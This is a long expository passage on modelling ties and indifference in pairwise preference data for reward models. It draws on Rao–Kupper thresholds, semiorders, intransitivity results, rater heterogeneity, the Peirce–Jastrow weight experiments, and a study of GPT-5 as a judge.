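In their symmetry theorem, Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds on the two sides must mirror each other if showing the same two responses in the opposite order only reverses the sign of the answer. Let tₖ be the threshold for grade k on the positive side and sₖ the one on the negative side, so that raters answer "worse by grade k or more" when the noisy difference is below sₖ. At a gap of d, the chance of "better by grade k or more" is σ(d − tₖ). After the swap the gap is −d, and the chance of "worse by grade k or more" is σ(sₖ + d). If these are equal for every d, then sₖ = −tₖ.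 Symmetric thresholds halve the number of values to estimate, and Afsharrad and colleagues found that they usually worked better than separate ones.

They suggest that separate thresholds could capture loss aversion, or a greater reluctance to endorse a response strongly than to criticise one. This seems doubtful for pairwise answers, because "a is much better than b" and "b is much worse than a" describe the same judgment. Separate thresholds can capture only effects that depend on the order of the responses, such as a preference for whichever is on the left. For example, a bonus of 1 for the left-hand response has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 1.

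The fitted range for "same" is also harder to interpret in HelpSteer3, one of the two training datasets, because ties there come from averaging annotators' scores. The range partly reflects disagreement between annotators, so it need not match any one annotator's reporting threshold.

### Thresholds and noise

The formulas so far measure everything in units of the noise. If we write the size of the noise as τ, the Rao–Kupper model becomes

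P(a over b) = σ((d − t) / τ)

Multiplying d, t and τ by the same number doesn't change the model's answers. For example, a gap of 1 with a threshold of 1.5 and noise of 1 gives the same answers as a gap of 2 with a threshold of 3 and noise of 2. We can therefore estimate the threshold from comparisons only relative to the noise. A fitted threshold of 1.5 doesn't tell us how much better a response must be on an absolute scale for raters to report a preference, and we can't directly compare thresholds from two reward models trained on different raters.

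Less noise can also mean more ties. Suppose two raters both have a threshold of 1, but one has noise of 1 and the other noise of 0.5. For two equal responses, the noisier rater reports a tie 46% of the time and the steadier rater 76%, because large errors push the noisier rater past the threshold more often. When the gap between the responses is 2, the noisier rater reports more ties, 22% compared with 12%. A high overall tie rate therefore does not necessarily mean that raters are careless.

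As the noise shrinks towards zero, raters state a preference when the gap exceeds t and answer "same" when it is smaller, so their answers form a semiorder. Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial has separate models for limited discernment and for noise. The Rao–Kupper model combines the two, so it can fit raters who have a threshold but apply it inconsistently.

### Thresholds that differ between raters

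Researchers who teach robots from human preferences have used a threshold for the same reason as Rao and Kupper. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate. A user asked to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second cannot tell the two apart, so the paper adds the answer "About Equal". It uses the Rao–Kupper formula and calls the threshold t the minimum perceivable difference. The robot scores a movement by a weighted sum of features, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles, and updates its estimate of the weights after each answer.

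The "About Equal" option also fixed a fault in a popular method for choosing questions. Without the option, that method's objective gave its best possible score to a question offering two identical movements, which teaches the robot nothing. The alternative method that Bıyık and colleagues propose worked better with or without the option. In simulations on four tasks, the option reduced wrong answers. On three of the tasks, the robots also learned more when they used the "About Equal" answers than when they discarded them, and on the fourth, using them made little difference. The experiments with human participants used only forced choices, so they did not test whether people's ties follow the formula.

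People may differ in how readily they report a tie. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users with thresholds from 0 to 2, so the share of ties between equally good movements ranged from 0% to 76%. The robot learned faster when it knew each user's threshold in advance, but even when it had to learn the threshold along with the user's preferences, it did better than with forced choices. Because the simulated users followed the model exactly, this shows that a learner can estimate a personal threshold if the model is right.

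A developer could replace the threshold t with a separate value for each rater while keeping one score per response. Using a single threshold when raters differ can distort the results. Suppose half the raters have a threshold of 0.5 and half have a threshold of 2.5. Together they report ties for 55% of pairs with equal scores and 21% of pairs with a gap of 3. A single threshold of 1.23 matches the 55% but predicts ties for only 13% of pairs with a gap of 3. A developer might take the extra ties at wide gaps as evidence for a different tie curve, when they come from mixing two kinds of rater.

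Mixing raters can produce non-transitive triples when every individual's ties are transitive. Suppose one rater calls a, b and c the same, and another always ranks c above b and b above a. If the first rater judges a against b and b against c, and the second judges a against c, the dataset contains a non-transitive triple that neither rater would have produced alone. A developer could detect this only with a record of who judged which pair.

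To estimate each person's threshold, a developer needs many answers from that person, preferably on responses that others have also judged. Shared responses also let the developer compare how noisy two raters are, if the model uses the same scores for both. The less noisy rater's preferences become consistent faster as the gap between scores grows. If each rater had separate scores, a difference in noise would look the same as a difference in how strongly they care.

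### Thresholds that differ between prompts

Because some prompts are harder to judge than others, a developer could let the threshold t depend on the prompt. The reward model would then output a score for each response and a threshold for each prompt. The gated version of Davidson's model in *Interpretable Feature Discovery* allows something similar, since both the gate and the choice can depend on other recorded information.

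A threshold that depends only on the prompt avoids the problem with item-specific thresholds that the three short answers and the long proof illustrated. Reward models normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the responses that raters compare share one threshold. Setting the threshold by prompt also addresses part of Dzhafarov and Colonius's objection, because equally good short answers to an easy question could tie more often than equally good proofs.

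Most prompts have too few comparisons to estimate a threshold for each one, so the network would have to predict it from the prompt's text. A tie could mean that raters have a high threshold for the prompt or that the two responses are close in quality, and one comparison is not enough to tell which. Comparing several responses of clearly different quality to the same prompt would help, because a high threshold would produce ties even between responses that are far apart in quality.

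## The view that ties have several causes which one score cannot express

A threshold model attributes every tie to a small gap between two latent scores. But raters may also report a tie because the responses have different strengths, because the raters cannot compare them, or because the prompt was so easy that both responses are right. In a dataset of forced choices, a pair can look tied because raters disagree about which response is better. If so, the same data can have several causes, and one score per response cannot distinguish them.

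### Several attributes

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a choice rule that combines a threshold with more than one attribute. An employer cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants differ by more than 3 IQ points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder because it considers attributes in order of importance, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then the next, and applies a semiorder's threshold. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) defines the rule as choosing between two options by the first criterion that separates them by more than a fixed threshold.

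The next table uses Tversky's numbers for three responses, with accuracy as the more important attribute and an accuracy threshold of 1.

| Response | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

The accuracy of x and y differs by only 1, which is within the threshold, so the rater goes by style and picks x. For the same reason, the rater picks y over z. But z leads x by 2 in accuracy, so the rater picks z over x, and the preferences form a cycle.

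On accuracy alone, x ties with y and y ties with z, but z beats x, so the ties are non-transitive. Style then breaks both ties and turns the triple into a cycle. Forced choices can therefore turn non-transitive ties into cycles if raters decide by a less important attribute instead of guessing. If the interface allows ties and the rater also ignores style differences of 2 or less, the rater answers "same" for x and y and for y and z, but still prefers z to x.

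Tversky tested the rule with five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 along the series while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Cards showed the chance only as a coloured sector of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and the eight whose choices showed signs of the pattern then compared every pair 20 times over five weeks. They did not have the option of calling two gambles equally good.

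Six of the eight students had majority choices that were not transitive, and a statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. One student favoured the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, choosing each gamble over the next in 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of trials, but chose the last gamble over the first in 85% of trials.

Tversky selected the students, so the experiment can't show how common the rule is, and he did not intend it to. A ranking that changes but is always transitive could also explain much of the pattern. At any moment, such a ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices in the cycle, so the five rates could add up to no more than 4. This student's rates add up to 4.1, and 20 trials per pair are too few to distinguish that from 4. Another student's explanation fits Tversky's rule better. This student reported going by the prize when gambles were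 neighbours, because they differed little, and by the odds when gambles were far apart.

### Ng's result

Raters need not take attributes in strict order of importance for cycles to appear. Suppose a rater scores each attribute, ignores any difference that does not exceed that attribute's threshold, and adds up the remaining differences, each multiplied by a weight. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng worked out what can then go wrong. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, states the result in a form that comes to this:

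| Attributes | Possible failure of transitivity |
|---|---|
| One | a ties with b, b ties with c, c beats a |
| Two, with weight × threshold equal for both | a beats b, b ties with c, c beats a |
| Two, with weight × threshold unequal | a beats b, b beats c, c beats a |
| Three or more | a beats b, b beats c, c beats a |

The case of one attribute is the familiar semiorder, which allows non-transitive ties but no cycles.

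Suppose there are two attributes, accuracy and style, each with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 1. Response a scores 4.5 for accuracy and 2.2 for style, b scores 3 for both, and c scores 3.7 for both. The rater prefers a to b because a leads by 1.5 in accuracy and trails by only 0.8 in style, which is below the threshold. The rater prefers c to a because c leads by 1.5 in style and trails by only 0.8 in accuracy. But c leads b by only 0.7 on each attribute, so the rater calls b and c the same.

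The two attributes add up to 6.0 for b, 6.7 for a and 7.4 for c, so the tied responses, b and c, have the totals that are furthest apart. No single score with a fixed threshold can reproduce these answers, because such a score produces a semiorder, in which strict preferences are transitive, and c would have to beat b.

The stated preferences still agree with the totals, as they always do when the weights and thresholds are equal. If both differences count, the rater is comparing totals. If only one counts, it is larger than the threshold and the ignored difference is not, so the preferred response has the higher total. The preferences therefore cannot form a cycle in this case.

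Unequal thresholds remove that protection. Suppose the accuracy threshold is 2 and the style threshold is 0.5, and x, y and z score 1, 2.5 and 4 on accuracy and 3, 2 and 1 on style. Each neighbouring pair differs by 1.5 in accuracy, which the rater ignores, and by 1 in style, which counts, so x beats y and y beats z. But z beats x, because both differences count and z's lead of 3 in accuracy exceeds x's lead of 2 in style.

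With three attributes, preferences can form a cycle even when the thresholds are equal. Suppose each threshold is 1.5 and the scores are (3, 2, 1) for a, (1, 3, 2) for b and (2, 1, 3) for c. In each pair only one difference is large enough to count, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, even though each response's scores total 6.

Klimenko also considers a smoother rule, in which the rater discounts small differences as probable noise instead of ignoring them. Cycles remain possible with two or more attributes unless the weighted thresholds are all the same. They disappear if the rater merges the attributes into an overall score before applying a threshold. A defender of one score can therefore accept Ng's result and hold that raters form an overall impression first. Developers could check this by asking the same raters to judge accuracy and style separately and also make an overall comparison.

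### Reward models that allow cycles

A reward model can represent cycles if it gives each response more than one number. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model of this kind. It combines the numbers of two responses into a comparison score s(a, b), which changes sign when the responses swap places, and the chance of preferring a is the logistic function of s(a, b). With two numbers per response, a simple formula with this property is

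s(a, b) = a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁

If the second number is 1 for every response, the comparison score reduces to a₁ − b₁, as in the Bradley–Terry model. But with a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87), the score is 0.87 for a over b, for b over c and for c over a. The model then predicts that raters make each of these choices about 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the three pairs with equal weight could only predict 50% for each.

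*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained both kinds of model from the same small language model and reports that the general one captured cyclic preferences that the Bradley–Terry model struggled with. But a model that captures cycles does not necessarily allow for ties. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which builds on the same idea, assumes that every comparison has one of two outcomes, so it has no way to represent a tie, and neither does the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who also wanted to predict ties could replace the score gap in the Rao–Kupper formula with s(a, b), but would need data from raters who could report ties.

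Allowing cycles also makes the model harder to use, because a cycle has no best response. Klimenko suggests ranking items by their average result against a reference group. But if preferences are cyclic, the order of two items can depend on which others are in the group, so adding a poor response could change which of two good ones ranks higher.

### Incomparability and the small-improvement test

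A rater may find neither of two items better without finding them equally good. Suppose a rater reads a funny wedding speech and a moving one and cannot say that either is better. Someone then corrects a clumsy sentence in the funny speech, and the rater prefers the corrected version to the original. If the two original speeches were equally good, the corrected one would be better than the moving one. If the rater still says that neither is better, the original speeches were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test and often use it to argue that some items are incomparable.

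The rater's answers form a non-transitive triple. The original funny speech ties with the moving one, the moving one ties with the corrected version of the funny speech, and the rater prefers the corrected version to the original. A single score with a threshold can give the same answers. If the threshold is 1 and the original scores 0, the moving speech 0.6 and the corrected version 1.2, the rater notices the correction but cannot tell the moving speech from either version. The test rules out exact equality between the funny and moving speeches, but it can't by itself show whether they are incomparable or differ by too little to notice.

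Suppose an editor improves the funny speech twice, the rater clearly prefers each version to the one before, and the moving speech still ties with all three versions. This pattern violates the third semiorder axiom, so a single score with a fixed threshold cannot produce it. But the same pattern would appear if the moving speech were comparable with the others but unusually hard to judge, like the long proof that tied with three short answers of different quality. A separate "cannot compare" answer, like the one Christiano and colleagues offered, at least lets raters record the distinction as they see it.

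Under either explanation, equal scores are a poor target for the moving speech and the first draft, because a Bradley–Terry model that scores them equally must predict that the corrected speech beats both equally often.

Philosophers also disagree about what relation holds between such items. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, uses the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, stipulating that neither is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. One view is that the two are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues that they are comparable, through a fourth relation she calls parity.

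Chang's chaining argument starts from Talentlessi, an imaginary and awful sculptor. Mozart is far more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, would turn Talentlessi into a sculptor as good as Michelangelo. Chang holds that one such improvement cannot turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not. Applying this at each step shows that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart. Since Michelangelo is neither better than Mozart, worse, nor equal, a fourth relation must hold between them.

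Elson objects that this looks like the sorites argument, in which grains are removed from a heap one at a time. If the boundary between comparable and incomparable sculptors is vague, Chang's principle about small improvements may seem true for the same reason that removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, and it may be no more reliable. If the boundary is sharp, some single improvement crosses it. In asserting her principle, Chang is then only denying what her opponents believe, and the chain adds nothing to the argument.

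Chang had anticipated the comparison with heaps, and argued that incomparability is not just vagueness about whether one item is better, worse or equal. Elson replies that this does not rule out another kind of vagueness, since Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable with Mozart even if it is vague where incomparability begins and ends. He claims only that the chaining argument cannot establish parity, not that parity is false.

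A developer can decide what to do with a tie without settling this dispute, because both sides deny that Mozart and Michelangelo are equally creative. The zone of incomparability is a bigger problem for a threshold model. Many sculptors of different ability could fall within Mozart's zone, even though a critic could easily rank them against each other. The threshold would then have to be wider for a sculptor and a composer than for two sculptors. Similarly, if a prompt allows either a poem or an essay, a single threshold may be too narrow for comparing a poem with an essay and too wide for comparing two poems or two essays.

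### Easy prompts

The prompt may explain many of the ties on Arena, the public website for comparing language models. Leaderboards like Arena's rate each model and usually move two models' ratings closer together after a tie. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a tie shows that two models are equally able. Their three datasets had about 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of models that search the web and 30,000 of models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of comparisons in each dataset were ties.

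Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems, including Elo and an online version of the Bradley–Terry model. Under Elo, a model that leads by 200 points has an expected result of 0.76, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so it loses points if it ties. They went through the comparisons in order and predicted each outcome before updating the ratings. They predicted a tie when the two models' chances were within a margin tuned on the first 5% of the data.

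Ignoring ties when updating the ratings made the predictions more accurate, even though some of the outcomes to be predicted were ties. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (a chess rating system) and 0.5% for TrueSkill (Microsoft's system for matching video game players). These gains are small; Bradley–Terry accuracy on the search data, for example, rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the gains did not come from using less data.

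Tang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 comparisons from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the ratings of the two models being compared made little difference. Even in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, ties were only 4% to 11% less likely.

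This is good evidence against treating a tie as a sign that two models are equally able, but it is weaker evidence about reward models. A leaderboard gives each model one rating for all prompts, whereas a reward model scores each response to each prompt. If two models of very different ability both answer that Paris is the capital of France, their ratings are far apart but their responses are equally good. A reward model can account for that tie by giving the two responses similar scores. Showing that one score per response is not enough would require evidence that the frequency of ties depends on the prompt even when the gap in quality between responses is the same.

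The results are also stronger evidence against the usual way of updating ratings than against thresholds. Of the four systems, only TrueSkill uses a threshold for ties in its updates, and it gained least from ignoring ties. This difference is only suggestive, since Glicko-2 has no such threshold and gained almost as little.

### What an even split can mean

When raters must choose, a pair can look tied even though no rater considers it tied. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split of anonymous forced choices is compatible with three situations: every rater chooses at random, half the raters always prefer a and half always prefer b, or every rater considers the pair tied and guesses. Collecting more such choices, even from more raters, cannot distinguish these cases.

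| Situation | Share choosing a | Same choice when a rater repeats the question | "Same" answers, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences vary at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone considers the pair tied | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer who wants to tell random preferences, ties and opposed camps apart needs to repeat the question to the same raters and also offer a "same" option. Repetition alone reveals the opposed camps but does not separate random preferences from ties, while a "same" option alone reveals the ties but leaves random preferences mixed with opposed camps.

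The theorem also covers uneven splits and mixtures of the three cases. Count a preference for a as +1, a preference for b as −1 and a tie as 0. Saravanan and colleagues describe each pair by three quantities:

- μ is the average answer over all raters.
- α is the share of answers that would be neither a nor b if raters had that option.
- τ is the variance between raters in their own average answers, which measures lasting disagreement.

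The share of forced choices for a is (1 + μ) / 2, so forced choices determine μ. They leave α and τ open within these limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|
τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If 70% of raters choose a, μ is 0.4 and the hidden share of ties can be anything from 0 to 60%. At the upper limit, 40% of raters prefer a, nobody prefers b, and the remaining 60% consider the pair tied and split evenly when forced to choose.

We can determine τ by asking raters the same question twice. The chance that two different raters disagree, minus the chance that one rater gives different answers on the two occasions, equals τ / 2. Suppose a quarter of raters always prefer a, a quarter always prefer b, and half always consider the pair tied. When forced to choose, two different raters disagree half the time and one rater gives different answers a quarter of the time, so τ is 0.5. We would get the same figures if nobody considered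 the pair tied and each rater chose a personal favourite about 85% of the time. We could only distinguish these two cases by giving raters a "same" option.

These results depend on several assumptions. Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters who consider a pair tied choose between the responses with equal probability when forced, as Liu and colleagues did when correcting the gaps fitted to forced choices. They argue that this assumption is the most favourable to forced choices, because an unknown bias in the guesses would only add confusion. That is true of a bias unrelated to the responses, such as always choosing the one on the left. But if raters follow a faint impression of which response is better, forced choices contain information that a "same" answer would omit.

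They also assume that a rater's repeated answers are independent once the rater's type is known. A rater who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it would appear to have a firm preference. The quantity α includes refusals and incomparability as well as ties, so a single "same" or "no answer" button would not separate those causes. The experiments use only artificial data built to match the theorem, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show that human raters behave this way.

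### Recovering the preferences of different groups

If raters belong to opposed camps, one score may not even represent their average preference. Suppose a leads b by 2 for 60% of raters and trails by 4 for the other 40%. Then a's average lead is −0.4, which favours b. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group chooses a 88% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so 54% of all choices favour a. A population in which a leads by 0.14 for everyone would produce the same share. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences when raters differ.

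Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask what kind of answer from raters would reveal the different groups among them. In their model, each rater scores a response by adding up its features, such as relevance and style, with personal weights β. If half the raters have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights −β, raters split evenly on every pair of responses. This is true for any β, including zero, when nobody cares about any of the features. One two-way choice per rater therefore cannot show how strongly the groups disagree or what they disagree about, even with infinitely many raters.

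Their solution is to have each rater pick a favourite from three responses. They call this a ternary preference, meaning that the rater chooses among three responses, not among "a", "b" and "same". To see why this helps, suppose three responses differ only in formality, with values −1, 0 and 1. Half the raters like formality with weight β, and the other half dislike it with the same weight.

| Weight β | Split for any two of the responses | Share choosing the middle response out of three |
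|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 33% |
| 1 | 50/50 | 24% |
| 3 | 50/50 | 5% |

As disagreement grows, fewer raters choose the middle response, because each camp chooses the response at its own extreme. Pairwise comparisons do not show this, because the two camps' preferences cancel out in every pair.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from earlier work in econometrics. Under this theorem, if each of infinitely many raters makes one choice from at least three options, those choices are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The choices must follow the logistic formula, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The features must vary enough to separate different tastes, raters' tastes must be unrelated to the responses they see, and extreme weights must be rare enough. A reward model based on a large neural network does not obviously meet the requirement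 that the features be known.

Many two-way choices from each rater would also work if the pairs were varied enough. The number of choices needed grows with the number of weights, so Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic reward models.

They tested the idea on artificial raters who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and answered only one question. The algorithm sorted the raters into hidden groups and trained a language model for each group. For the two opposite personalities, the best of these models predicted preferences with 58% accuracy after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after two-way choices. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices, at 63% compared with 65%. All of these accuracies were below the 71% to 77% reached by models trained on the true groups with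 much more data.

Asking raters to pick a favourite from three responses can reveal groups with opposing preferences, but it is still a forced choice. A rater who finds the best two equally good has to pick one arbitrarily, and the model has no separate outcome for such a tie.

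## Whether items reported as tied can still be told apart

Raters who have called two items the same may still pick the better one more often than chance when they have to choose. If they do, "same" reflects a rule about when to report a difference, as in Halpern's model of the robot taster. If their picks are no better than chance, the tie reflects a limit on what they can perceive or prefer, as Luce held. The answer also affects how useful forced choices are as training data. Liu and colleagues' correction for fitted gaps and Saravanan and colleagues' theorem on repeated questions both assume that a rater who considers two responses tied picks one at random.

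The Rao–Kupper model shows what to look for. Suppose that a rater answers "same" when the noisy difference is smaller than a threshold t, and that when forced to choose, the rater goes by the sign of that same difference. Among pairs with a score gap of d that the rater calls the same, forced choices favour the better item this often:

P(better item chosen, given a tie) = (σ(t − d) − σ(−d)) / (σ(t − d) − σ(−t − d))

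With t = 1.5, the rater would be right 58% of the time at a gap of 0.5, 65% at a gap of 1 and 74% at a gap of 2. A rater guessing at random would be right 50% of the time at every gap.

### Guesses about small weights

In the 1880s, psychologists who followed Fechner held that people can't tell two sensations apart unless they differ by a minimum ratio. Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested this in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). They reasoned that below such a minimum, people should be wrong as often as right. They expected instead that errors in judging weight come from many small disturbances between the skin and the brain, like errors in astronomical measurement. In that case, people would name the heavier of two weights more often than not, however small the difference.

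They adapted a post-office scale so that its beam pressed on the subject's fingertip with a quarter of the weight in the pan, which held one kilogram. In each trial, the operator either lowered a small extra weight into the pan and then lifted it out, or started with the extra weight in place, lifted it out and put it back. A screen hid the operator's movements, and the subject had to say which sequence had occurred.

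The operator set the sequence by the colour of a card from a shuffled pack of 25, 12 of one colour and 13 of the other, so the subject could not predict it from the operator's habits. The subject also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant as much confidence as one could have about such sensations and 0 meant no preference for either answer, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". Subjects had to answer even then and could not report a tie, but a confidence of 0 comes close to one.

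Peirce and Jastrow were the only subjects. Subtracting the errors they list from the number of trials gives these results:

| Subject and extra weights | Trials | Trials with confidence 0 | Right answers at confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce: 15, 30 and 60 grams | 1,125 | 706 | 436 (62%) |
| Jastrow: 15, 30 and 60 grams | 1,975 | 1,123 | 783 (70%) |
| Jastrow: 5, 10 and 20 grams | 1,675 | 1,560 | 1,038 (67%) |

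Peirce's result is the weakest of the three, but it is about six standard deviations above the 353 right answers expected from guessing. His accuracy rose to 82% at a confidence of 1, 90% at 2 and 97% at 3. Peirce and Jastrow also report that answers given with the same confidence were right more often when the weights differed more, as the Rao–Kupper formula predicts for ties.

Average confidence roughly followed a formula in which p is the chance of a right answer and c is a constant:

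average confidence = c × log(p / (1 − p))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this logarithm is the gap between the two scores, so average confidence would be proportional to the gap and zero only when the scores are equal. Individual ratings were much coarser, since most were 0.

The boundary between ratings of 0 and 1 also moved. When Jastrow switched to the smaller set of weights, his judgment improved but his confidence fell sharply. The share of trials he rated 0 rose from 57% to 93%, partly because the differences were smaller. Peirce and Jastrow explain his loss of confidence by saying that he no longer remembered how a 60-gram difference felt. A rater who sees only closely matched responses might similarly report more ties than one who also sees clear differences.

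The experiment has weaknesses. Both subjects knew what they hoped to find. Jastrow also got into the habit of remembering how many trials of each kind had occurred in a set and answering accordingly. Each set had 12 or 13 of each kind, so he could guess right late in a set without any sensation on that trial. But the paper mentions this habit only for Jastrow's later results, so the habit does not explain Peirce's 62%.

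Cristalli and Jackson (2023), in *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus*, rebuilt the scale and made 600 judgments between them, 200 at each extra weight (15, 30 and 60 grams). They too were right well over half the time when they felt they were guessing. Their overall accuracy rose gradually with the extra weight, with no sudden jump. They did not test whether their accuracy at 15 grams was significantly better than chance, and they were again their own subjects.

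### Whether a threshold can survive

A defender of thresholds can reply that people either notice a difference or guess, and that subjects sometimes gave a 0 even when they had noticed one. If noticing a difference always leads to the right answer, Peirce must have noticed one in 24% of his zeros and Jastrow in 39% of his in the first series. Their definition of a 0 allows for this, since it meant only that the subject was aware of no preference when attending as closely as was convenient. But a defender who gives this reply concedes that subjects reported no preference when they had detected something, so a report of a tie would still depend partly on a reporting rule.

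Luce proposed a more flexible threshold theory in 1963. *The ignored alternative* (Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2016) compares it with two rivals, using tasks in which a person says whether a signal was present. In the older high-threshold theory, only a signal can trigger detection, and a person who detects nothing guesses. Luce's theory also has just two states, detection and non-detection, but noise can trigger detection too, and a cautious person may answer "no" despite detecting something. In signal detection theory, the evidence varies continuously, and the person answers "yes" when it exceeds a criterion that can shift with the rewards.

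Luce's theory allows good performance in forced choices. Suppose an item with a signal causes detection 50% of the time and an item without one causes it 20% of the time. If only one item causes detection, the person picks it, and otherwise the person guesses. The chance of picking the item with the signal is

0.5 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.65

If the person could answer "same", and did so whenever both items led to the same state, half of all comparisons would be ties. A forced choice on those tied pairs would be right only 50% of the time, whereas a continuous theory predicts higher accuracy. An experiment on ties could therefore distinguish the two theories, provided people report their states faithfully.

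Most of the evidence comes from tasks without ties. Researchers can vary the rewards so that people say "yes" more or less readily, then plot correct detections against false alarms. The high-threshold theory predicts a straight line, Luce's theory predicts two straight segments that meet at a corner, and the standard version of signal detection theory predicts a smooth curve. In a 1961 visual experiment with four participants, the curve fitted well and the straight line fitted badly. Luce's segments came close to the data except at the corner, and he suggested that people had switched between cautious and liberal strategies there. In a 1965 forced-choice experiment with eight participants, a similar plot formed the straight line that Luce's theory predicts for that task.

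Rankings can also test these theories. Suppose a person sees three items, one of which they studied earlier, and ranks them by how likely each is to be the studied one. Under the high-threshold theory, a wrong first choice means the person did not detect the studied item, so their second choice is a guess and is right 50% of the time. Under Luce's theory, with the same detection rates of 50% and 20%, the second choice is right 56% of the time, because the person may have detected both the studied item and the one they wrongly put first. Signal detection theory also predicts more than 50%. Ranking data are evidence against the high-threshold theory, but Kellen and colleagues found that Luce's theory fits memory data at least as well as the most popular signal detection model.

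Evidence from hearing also leaves room for discrete states. *An Evaluation of Psychophysical Models of Auditory Change Perception* reports that a discrete-state model, based on random events that occur at a low rate, describes how listeners detect small changes in sound intensity better than either the continuous Gaussian model or the high-threshold model. The evidence counts most against the simplest version of the threshold view, in which people can only guess about any difference below a fixed size.

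### The belief that small differences disappear

Many people believe there is a threshold below which a difference can't be perceived. Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, asked 37 psychology students and 100 online workers whether statements about perception were true. One statement was that as two weights become more similar, people at some point can no longer feel which is heavier. For each question, between 72.5% and 94.4% of answers favoured a threshold.

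The participants also imagined holding two bags of 3,000 grains of sand while someone added a grain to one bag or removed a grain from it. At least 96% of each group said their chance of identifying the changed bag would be exactly 50%. On average, students thought it would take 418 grains to feel a difference and online workers thought it would take 461, excluding 17 people who gave numbers above 1,000.

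Signal detection theory predicts that people would answer correctly about 50.08% of the time for a difference of one grain. Sanford and Halberda estimate that distinguishing this from guessing would take around 100,000 trials, but it would take more than a million, because the random error over 100,000 trials is about 0.16 percentage points, twice the size of the effect. A larger effect is more practical to detect. In an earlier experiment, Sanford and Halberda found that people picked the larger of two groups of 50 and 51 dots 51.3% of the time, which was reliably above chance.

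A survey of beliefs is a reason for caution about Luce's coffee cups, which are only a thought experiment, although such a survey cannot show how perception works. Sanford and Halberda distinguish the smallest difference at which people choose better than chance from the smallest difference they are aware of. They deny that there is a threshold for better-than-chance choice above the physical limits of the senses, and leave open whether there is one for awareness. Luce's taster could therefore correctly report feeling no difference between neighbouring cups and still pick the sweeter one slightly more often than not.

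### Equal scores from a language model

LLM judges can also give two responses equal scores and still prefer one when comparing them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score responses to Arena prompts one at a time from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which left many responses tied. Landesberg then had it compare 7,000 pairs directly and allowed it to declare a tie. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%.

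In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had given both responses the same score although the reference preferred one of them. When it compared the two responses in each pair directly, it picked one 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with a small gap in the reference to 94.1% for pairs with a large one.

The dataset came with a score from 0 to 1 for each response, and Landesberg used these scores as the reference without collecting new human votes. The 78.5% therefore measures agreement with those scores, and people might agree with GPT-5's choices more or less often.

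GPT-5 scored each response separately, so these equal scores do not mean that it compared two responses and answered "same". Two responses tied because they received the same score on a coarse scale, as two cups do when Halpern's error-free sensor gives them the same reading. Such ties are transitive, like those from other ratings of single responses.

A direct comparison avoids the coarse scale, and Landesberg attributes much of the improvement to this. But comparing directly also lets the model read the two responses side by side, which may improve its judgment. Landesberg also rounded the scores to 20 levels, found that almost nothing changed, and concluded that coarseness was not the whole explanation. This is weak evidence, since the original scores already had only about 20 values.

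The ties GPT-5 declared in direct comparisons look more like the result of a reporting threshold. It picked neither response in about 77 of the 3,662 pairs, although it was shown both and the reference ranked one higher. To test whether it could still tell those responses apart, a researcher would have to repeat the comparisons without the tie option.

### Preferences without a right answer

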